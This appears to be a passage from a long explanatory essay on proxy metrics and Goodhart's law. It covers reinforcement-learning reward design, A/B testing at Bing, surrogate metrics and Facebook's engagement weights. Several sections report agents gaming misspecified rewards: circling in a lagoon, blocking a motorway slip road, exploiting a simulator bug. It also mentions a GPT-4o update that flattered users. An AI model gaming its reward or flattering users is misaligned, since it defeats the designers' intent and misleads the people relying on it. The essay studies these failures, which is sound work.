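where $\gamma$ is the usual discount factor. Ignore the discount for a moment, and suppose the start of a boat race has a potential of 0 and the halfway mark a potential of 50. Reaching halfway earns 50, but going back to the start costs 50. Any route that returns to where it began earns nothing extra, however often the boat repeats it.

The same cancellation works with a discount. Over the first $T$ steps of a run, the extra rewards add up to

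$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In a run that never ends, the first term on the right goes to 0 as $T$ grows. In a run that ends, the designer can remove that term by giving every end state a potential of 0. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking, including the best policy, unchanged. This makes the shaped reward equivalent to the original in Skalse and colleagues' sense, which is the one useful exception their theorem allows.

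Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore has to know something about the environment to be sure it is safe. They show how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from a series of subgoals. A potential helps the agent learn the original reward faster but cannot correct that reward, so if the original is the CoastRunners score, the best policy is still to circle in the lagoon.

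### Experiments with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, each with one of three kinds of fault, then trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on the true rewards. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

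| Fault in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right factors, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Different measure of the same thing | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the clearest example, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars into the traffic, slowing it slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway never had to brake, but the passengers on the slip road never finished their commutes.

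Kinds of capability other than network size also mattered. In one Riverraid task where larger networks had done no harm, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Some Riverraid agents also exploited a simulator bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over 30 runs of each agent they examined. It was usually strongly positive, even when the true reward fell, and was negative only in the motorway case. A weak correlation therefore does not explain most of the failures. Even if a designer checks that the two rewards rise together in ordinary behaviour, a more capable agent can still raise the proxy while the true reward falls.

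Some of the results depend on whose goal counts as the true one. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. A patient who could afford the insulin might call that a success. In the COVID task, larger networks kept both infections and restrictions low by acting early. They did worse only on the political damage from imposing rules before the public could see a reason for them.

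Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the failures automatically by comparing each agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Watching the trend in the true reward would not have predicted the sudden failures either, because they gave little warning.

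### Stopping before the true reward falls

If the true reward tends to rise before it falls, designers could stop training at the peak, but they usually cannot see it because they can measure only the proxy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found a rule for when to stop that uses only the proxy and a limit on how wrong the proxy could be.

Each policy can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Together, all the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to the direction in which its total rises fastest. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, both rewards rise at first. When the path hits a face, it has to turn along the surface, where the proxy reward still rises but more slowly. After one of these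 turns, the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the designers are confident that the two directions are at most an angle $\theta$ apart. If the path now runs at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction, the true reward could be falling once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. The designers can work out $\varphi$ from how quickly the proxy is still rising. The rule is to stop at policy $\pi_i$ as soon as

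$$\frac{J_2(\pi_{i+1})-J_2(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert} < g\,\sin\theta$$

The left side is the rate at which proxy reward is gained per unit of distance, and $g$ is the maximum possible rate. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training stops when the rate falls below half of $g$.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure includes drops of any size and comes from random rewards, so it does not estimate how often a carefully written reward would fail.

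The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. This happens because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy could begin to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The method suits tasks where a decline would be worse than a mediocre result, and its guarantee fails if the designers set $\theta$ too low.

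### How practitioners write rewards

In practice, people arrive at a proxy by tinkering, though the mathematics treats it as given. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. These practitioners would write a reward, train an agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the numbers.

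Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts design rewards for a small task. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The experts chose a training algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

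Even in this tiny world, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to a misunderstanding of what a reward does. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas a training algorithm adds up the rewards over time.

A rating can rank states in the right order and still reward the wrong behaviour, as an invented example shows. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. A typical round consists of 10 steps of eating, 6 steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, and 6 steps back while only hungry. The round earns 14.8 over 22 steps, or about 0.67 a step. An agent that stays by the water and drinks, without ever eating, earns more, at nearly 0.8 a step.

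The study also found that 68% of the experts had *overfitted* their reward, meaning that it suited the algorithm or settings they had tested it with but did worse than an alternative across other algorithms or settings. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues compared thousands of candidate rewards for the same task. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking bore little resemblance to the old one. A reward may therefore need retesting whenever its designers change the training method.

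### The written reward as evidence

If people write rewards this way, an agent that takes them literally is relying on them too much. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent considers various possible goals and asks how likely a designer with each goal would have been to write this reward. With $r^{\star}$ for the true reward and $\tilde r$ for the written one, Bayes' rule gives

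$$P(r^{\star}\mid\tilde r)\;\propto\;P(\tilde r\mid r^{\star})\,P(r^{\star})$$

The first factor on the right depends on where the designer tested the reward. Suppose the designer of a boat race tried out the points system on a course with no lagoon, where boats that hit the targets also finished the race. A designer who cared about finishing and one who cared about targets would both have been satisfied with that system. The written reward is therefore no evidence for one goal over the other, and if the agent began by assigning them equal probability, it still does when it first meets a lagoon.

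Suppose, continuing with the invented numbers, that finishing is worth 100 under either goal. With a two-minute limit, circling is worth 180 if the designer wants targets and 0 if the designer wants a finish. The average is 90, so an agent that maximises the average races. With a ten-minute limit, the average for circling rises to 450, and the same agent would circle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the method with cautious planning. An agent that picks the plan with the best worst case still races, because racing is worth 100 under either goal and circling might be worth nothing.

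Inverse reward design needs the true goal to be among the possibilities the agent considers, and it assumes that the written reward led to good behaviour where the designer tried it out. Booth and colleagues regard their study as support for the method, because the experts wrote rewards as rough indications of what they wanted. But more than half of those rewards favoured the wrong behaviour on the grid they were written for, which is a problem for the second assumption. After CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested approaches that relied less on the written reward, including imitating human players and learning from human feedback.

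A more recent method also treats the reward as uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trained agents to give less weight to a reward when several estimates of an action's long-term value differed, or when three simulated human raters disagreed about the reward itself. In tests against nine other training methods, on grid worlds and simulated walking robots, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%.

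The method assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimates or the raters disagree. That may be true when a situation is unfamiliar or a judgement is ambiguous, but neither was the case in the CoastRunners lagoon. After enough laps, the estimates would all agree on the value of the next three targets, and so would raters who went by the game's score.

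## Bing's search experiments: choosing what an A/B test should improve

Companies that run websites also have to choose a score by hand, but they can try each change on real users before adopting it, using *online controlled experiments*, better known as A/B tests. They pick the winning version by a single measure, the *overall evaluation criterion* (OEC). Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026) that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a software bug once produced excellent scores on two measures that the company's executives cared about most.

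### From random assignment to launch

Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a typical test in their textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. In 2012, a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. Nobody expected much from the idea, and more than six months passed before a developer decided to try it.

1. A program splits users at random into a *control* group, which sees the existing version, and a *treatment* group, which sees the new one. Users stay in the same group on every visit. Because chance alone decides who goes where, the version is the only thing that differs consistently between the groups.
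2. The site records what users do, and analysts calculate the OEC and other measures for each group.
3. The analysts check whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would explain.
4. The company decides whether to launch the new version for everyone. The OEC carries most weight, but managers also consider costs and benefits that it leaves out.

Within hours of starting, the headline test triggered an alert for suspiciously high revenue, which usually means a bug. But the 12% increase was real and worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, with no significant harm to the measures of user experience.

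Step 3 is necessary because two groups that see the same page will still differ a little by chance. If the metric has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across users and each group has $n$ users, the typical size of this chance difference, called the *standard error*, is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Analysts usually call a result *statistically significant* when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which happens 5% of the time when the versions are equally good.

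Suppose users average 10 visits a month with a standard deviation of 10. With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.14 visits, so a change has to reach about 2.8% to be significant. With a million users in each group, a change of 0.28% is enough.

The 5% threshold still lets through many false results when a company runs thousands of tests. Among 10,000 worthless changes, about 250 would show a significant gain by luck and another 250 a significant loss. Worthless changes are common. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in a paper also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measures they were meant to improve.

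### The bug that raised revenue

The same paper describes the Bing bug, which gave users in one experiment very poor search results. Distinct queries per user nevertheless rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People who did not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the poor results made the ads relatively more relevant.

The main long-term goals of Bing's executives included increasing its share of all search queries and its revenue per search. Judging changes by short-term queries and revenue would have favoured making Bing's results worse on purpose. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

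To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is useless for comparing versions, because the designers of the experiment decide how many users go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Bing would like this number to fall, provided that people still find what they came for. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, since satisfied users come back more often.

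The total number of queries per user can mislead. In an invented example, users in the control group have 10 sessions a month with 2.0 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. Users who get the poor results have 9.8 sessions with 2.3 queries in each, or about 22.5 in total. Queries per user have risen by almost 13%, although people are coming back 2% less often.

Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its OEC. Revenue remained in the OEC, but Bing weighs it against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, because a team judged on revenue alone could fill the site with ads. The longer headlines were a success by this standard because they raised revenue without significantly worsening those measures. Combining goals this way requires someone to decide how much one is worth in terms of another, a problem Facebook faced with its news feed.

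Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, found that sessions per user was very hard to improve during an experiment at Bing. If people's need to search stays constant, extra sessions have to come from a rival search engine, and few people change their habits within a couple of weeks. The measure is also so noisy that, in the invented example, a test with 10,000 users in each group would usually miss the 2% fall in sessions.

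### Predicting the long term

Sigerson and colleagues report that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, while companies usually track their long-term results quarterly or yearly. Companies therefore use short-term measures, called *surrogates*, to predict an experiment's long-term effects.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction. They use two sets of data. An experiment shows how a change affects the short-term measures $S$, and separate records show how those measures relate to the long-term outcome $Y$. The *surrogate index* is the average outcome among people in the records who have the same short-term results $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

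$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

Analysts calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' averages is the predicted long-term effect. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 3. If each extra maths point in the records is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 1 percentage point higher, the predicted effect on graduation is $4 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 1 = 5$ percentage points.

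The prediction is correct under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: among people with the same background characteristics, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. Smaller classes would break this assumption if they also taught social skills that raise earnings but not test scores.
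- *Comparability*: the short-term measures predict the outcome equally well in the experiment and in the records.

Nobody can test surrogacy with these two datasets, because the experiment lacks the long-term outcome and the records lack the treatment. Athey and colleagues checked it with a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. They set aside one site's long-term results and predicted them using records from three other sites. Employment, earnings and welfare data from the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the true long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller.

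A website poses a harder problem because a permanent change to it keeps affecting people after the test ends. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this violates surrogacy.

### The surrogate paradox

If the assumptions fail, a treatment can improve the surrogate but make the outcome worse, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. This is called the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heart rhythms, and people with such rhythms die of heart problems more often. Later trials found that the drug increased deaths from heart problems.

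*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging this danger. One is whether the treatment could also harm the outcome by a route other than the surrogate, as Bing's bug did when it raised the number of queries but gave users a reason to leave. Another is whether the people whose surrogate improves might be different from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate. For example, a website's reminder emails might bring back only people who would never pay for a subscription.

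Something else might also cause both the surrogate and the outcome. In an example from Kohavi, Tang and Xu, Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users see more of both and also tend to stay. A surrogate index built from these records could predict that an update with more crashes would reduce cancellations.

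Engagement measures have the same problem, since people with more free time use a site more both this week and next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden causes can make a surrogate index overestimate long-term effects, even when the change affects long-term outcomes only through the short-term measures. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

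### Learning a proxy from past experiments

A company that has run many experiments can avoid some of these problems by checking which short-term effects went with which long-term effects. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 tests from a large recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its *measured* effect in a test and the *true* effect on the long-term outcome:

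$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{alignment}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{spread}}}$$

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. Noise is the variance in the measured effect on the proxy due to chance, and spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across tests. Noise is inversely proportional to the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

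Suppose return visits have an alignment of 0.9 and a noise-to-spread ratio of 8, while clicks have an alignment of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.44. Return visits then have a quality of 0.30 and clicks 0.42, so clicks are the better guide. With ten times as many users, return visits are better, with a quality of 0.67 compared with 0.49 for clicks.

The calculation has to separate true effects from chance. If the treatment group happens to contain unusually many keen users, clicks and return visits both rise there, even though the new version affected neither. Across many tests, these chance differences make a proxy look better aligned than it is. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate the part due to chance and remove it. Their method assumes that new tests resemble old ones, so it may fail when a company starts making different kinds of changes.

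Zito, Greaves and colleagues examined the same trade-off at Google in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2025). Among 70 measures, those most sensitive to changes tended to be the least correlated with the long-term number of daily users. The researchers searched for weighted combinations of measures that were *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other combination was better on either sensitivity or correlation without being worse on the other.

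Zito and colleagues then tried one of these combinations on more than 500 later experiments. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term number of daily users did. When the long-term effect was significant, the combination detected it 72% of the time, against 40% for the short-term number. It never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction here, though they have seen this in under 1% of cases elsewhere. They refit the combination every five or six months, and recommend checking it by keeping a group of users who, for a long time, receive none of the changes approved using it.

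In some tests, analysts can measure both the proxy and the true goal, but the goal only roughly. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, worked out how much weight to give each. (In industry, a "north star" is the measure a company ultimately wants to raise.) In one Netflix programme, the goal was plays and the proxy was clicks, which were about six times as sensitive as plays. With 5 million users per group, the typical size, the best blend was 52% clicks and 48% plays. With fewer than about 2 million, the best blend was all clicks, and with 25 million it was about 90% plays.

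Chou's simulations also show that a company looking only at the proxy is more likely to approve a change with no effect on the goal when its tests are larger. A larger test detects smaller effects on clicks, including real ones that never lead to any plays. More data reduces the error from chance but not the gap between the proxy and the goal.

### What platform staff report

In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the conclusions of a one-day workshop they had held on how often an effect changes sign between the short and the long term. The 26 participants, experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, largely agreed that this is rare. They thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make more interesting papers. Kohavi and colleagues had likewise found no Microsoft experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant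 in the other.

Effects more commonly change in size than in direction. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. At Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could more than double between two months and a year.

The main statistical evidence comes from 200 A/B tests at Netflix, with 1,098 treatment groups. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of data to predict the results after 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. No change that looked good enough to launch after 14 days was significantly harmful after 63 days.

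The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the changes had no significant effect after 63 days. Someone who declared every change neutral without looking at the data would have been right that often. The 95% must also be approximate. Zhang and colleagues report that about 86.5% of the predictions were not significant, compared with 79% of the 63-day results, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

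Their figures for launches are more informative. If the 14-day prediction had been used to decide which changes to launch, 79% of those launched would have been significant gains after 63 days, but they would have included only 65% of all such gains. Zhang and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because shorter tests let a company try many more ideas. However, the outcome was an average over all 63 days, so it included the 14 days used to predict it, and two months is a short time for measuring long-term effects.

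The workshop paper lists exceptions, most of which involve the quality or relevance of what users see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook weakened its quality rules for some users, including those against clickbait | Posts and other items shown rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
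| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their queries | Users came back less often |

In the first and third cases, a company that judged the change by early engagement would have rejected an improvement. Participants also named some pricing experiments, and games that press players to spend money, which raises revenue until the players leave.

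The consensus is useful evidence because platform staff have seen thousands of unpublished tests, but it is weaker evidence about tests that ran only briefly. Teams usually stop ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large, and they stop obviously bad ones soonest. Long experiments tend to involve the most important changes, so they are not a random sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence remains scarce. Many of the participants also worked for the companies whose methods they were assessing.

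Even if the consensus is correct, it covers only the measures that companies track. Near-constant agreement between early and late effects on daily use would not show that people who use a site more are better off. A surrogate that has predicted well for ordinary changes may also stop doing so once teams try to raise it. In one participant's example of such "metric gaming", activity on day 7 has always predicted activity on day 60, so a team sends everyone a notification every seven days. This raises day-7 activity but breaks its relationship with day-60 activity, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

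### The winner's curse

Choosing the changes with the best measured results also leads a company to overestimate their effects, even when the OEC is exactly what the company wants. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which experimenters call the *winner's curse*. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that it arises when a company uses the same experiment to select a change and to estimate its effect. The overestimate grows when the data are noisier or the threshold for launching is higher.

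Suppose that the true effects of a company's ideas follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.25%, and that each test adds noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5%. The best estimate of a true effect $\Delta$, given the measured effect $\hat\Delta$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \hat\Delta] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\hat\Delta = \frac{0.0625}{0.0625+0.25}\,\hat\Delta = 0.2\,\hat\Delta$$

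A measured gain of 1% therefore implies an expected gain of only 0.2%. The measured gain is two standard errors from zero, so it counts as statistically significant, but there is about a 19% chance that the change does harm.

With four times as many users, the noise halves to 0.25% and the multiplier rises from 0.2 to 0.5. When tests differ in size, the correction can change which idea looks best. A measured gain of 1% in the smaller test gives an estimated gain of 0.2%, while a measured gain of 0.5% in the larger test gives 0.25%. If all the tests are the same size, the correction shrinks every result by the same proportion and the same idea wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore distinguishes experimenters who only need to pick the better version from those who need to know how much it gains.

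The correction depends on knowing how large true effects usually are. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, warn that a wrong assumption about this is especially harmful when a company looks only at winners, and they adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to limit the harm.

The error from chance is easier to deal with than the gap between the OEC and the intended goal. When a result is averaged over many thousands of users, its noise is close to a bell curve, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang found only the weak form of Goodhart's law in that case. The gap need not follow a bell curve, and adding users does not reduce it.

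### Checking the measure itself

An A/B test compares two versions on a measure that people chose beforehand, so a good result doesn't show that the measure was a good choice. Bing's staff recognised that queries and revenue were misleading because they had other evidence that the search results were bad. If a subtler change had produced the same numbers, they might have launched it. OpenAI's tests of a GPT-4o update also looked good, but after release the model turned out to flatter its users.

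Dmitriev and Wu describe how Bing made routine use of such outside knowledge. Staff collected past experiments, and a panel of experts worked with the people who had run each one to label it good or bad for users. They drew on user studies, feedback and any other information available, and avoided relying on the existing measures alone because that would have made those measures look better than they were. Analysts then counted how often each measure moved significantly in the direction of the label.

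More clicks on ads and more queries both tended to accompany changes that were bad for users, as with the bug. Sessions per user had the lowest score of the common measures because it rarely changed significantly. The share of queries that led to a click on an ordinary search result scored much higher.

Small changes in a measure's definition could matter a lot. One measure of effort was the time until a user's first click. It agreed with three times as many labels when analysts counted only clicks after which the user stayed away from Bing for at least 30 seconds.

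A measure that does well on past experiments can still fail on a new kind of change. Someone who searches for the time in Rome can read the answer at the top of the page and leave without clicking. Adding more such answers would help users but lower any score based on clicks.

The labels also depend on what people think a good result is, which can be unclear even when the measurements are clear. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) describes how a test at the video platform ShareChat might show fewer but longer sessions, with more videos viewed but fewer likes and comments. A larger test would measure each effect more precisely, but someone would still have to decide whether the new version was better.

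## Facebook's news feed: several goals in one weighted score

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, thought the company was slightly overvaluing the time people spent on the site and undervaluing their interactions with one another. Facebook therefore needed a rule for how much one kind of success was worth in terms of another, such as how many likes equalled a comment, in the feeds of about two billion people.

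### From predictions to a ranking

Facebook (2021) explains in an engineering post how it ranks a feed. The system collects the posts that a user's friends, groups and pages have shared since the last login, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system combines the predictions into one score:

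$$V = w_1Y_1 + w_2Y_2 + \dots + w_kY_k$$

Here $Y_1$ might be the predicted probability of a like and $Y_2$ the predicted probability of a comment, and each $w$ is the weight on the corresponding action. The system sorts the posts by $V$, then adjusts the order for variety so the user doesn't see several videos in a row. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the same basic sequence.

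Suppose a like has a weight of 1, an emoji reaction 5 and a long comment 30. A user has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's dog and a 1% chance of writing a long comment on it, so the photo scores $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a political post, a 4% chance of clicking "angry" and a 3% chance of writing a long comment, so the post scores $0.05 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.15$. The political post ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Most of the post's score comes from the chance of a long comment, which has the same weight whether it is insulting or kind.

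Turning several objectives into one number is called *scalarisation*, and a weighted sum is the most common way to do it.

### Points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the goal of Facebook's product teams would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Facebook turned the goal into an internal points system known as MSI. It used the points to measure the success of the change and arranged the feed to produce as many of them as possible.

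The points became public in 2021 through documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to the US authorities. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN Business) agree on most of the points.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
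| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The team had a little over a month to choose these numbers. Metz reports that it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. The team also looked at experiments in which some people's posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more those people would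 post. The weights therefore mixed the goal of promoting interactions that people value with the goal of keeping them posting.

### What the internal documents reported

In the short run, the change did much of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and, in most cases, raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose.

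Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One of them, a list of things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In November, Facebook found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative.

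Political parties adapted too, which is an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These accounts are weak evidence of how large the effect was. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own negative campaign. Facebook's tests of "downstream MSI" are better evidence. This part of the score ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In the tests, reducing the influence of downstream MSI on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Zuckerberg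 declined to extend the change widely if that would reduce engagement.

Facebook replied that the world's divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change was not their source. It added in a memo that polarisation had fallen in several countries with high social media use. Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, argued in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the reporting relied on selected quotations and treated every rejected proposal as wilful neglect, when some proposals had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. He did not discuss the weights. A country can become less polarised for many reasons while its feeds still favour angry posts, so falling polarisation does not disprove the narrower charge that the score rewarded such posts.

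### The angry reaction

The best-known weight is for the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. The company reduced all of them to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. That September, it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had reported that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. But managers rejected a proposal that year to give the emojis different values, because they were wary of distinguishing between emotions. Some staff pointed out that anger can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. According to a planning document that Metz quotes, the team chose between 0 and 0.5 after asking the communications staff which would be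 easier to defend in public.

Critics of the coverage, including a writer at Reason, noted that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. At equal weights, "love" contributed about 26 times as many points. This affects the average post's score, but ranking depends on the differences between posts, and angry clicks were concentrated on the posts Facebook least wanted to promote.

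After Facebook set the weight to zero, people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Facebook adjusted other weights at the same time, so the change to the emoji's weight may not explain all of the improvement. In the invented example above, the political post would still outrank the dog post, by 0.95 to 0.5.

### A comparison on Twitter

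Few of the Facebook documents compare the ranked feed with the same user's feed without ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made that comparison on Twitter, whose algorithm also ranked posts by predicted engagement. From 11 to 27 February 2023, they collected tweets from active American users' personalised timelines and the newest tweets from the accounts those users followed, then asked the users about both sets. They registered their main analyses in advance.

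The algorithm showed users more tweets that were emotionally charged or hostile towards political opponents, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see instead of by the proxy. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, because people favoured tweets from their own side.

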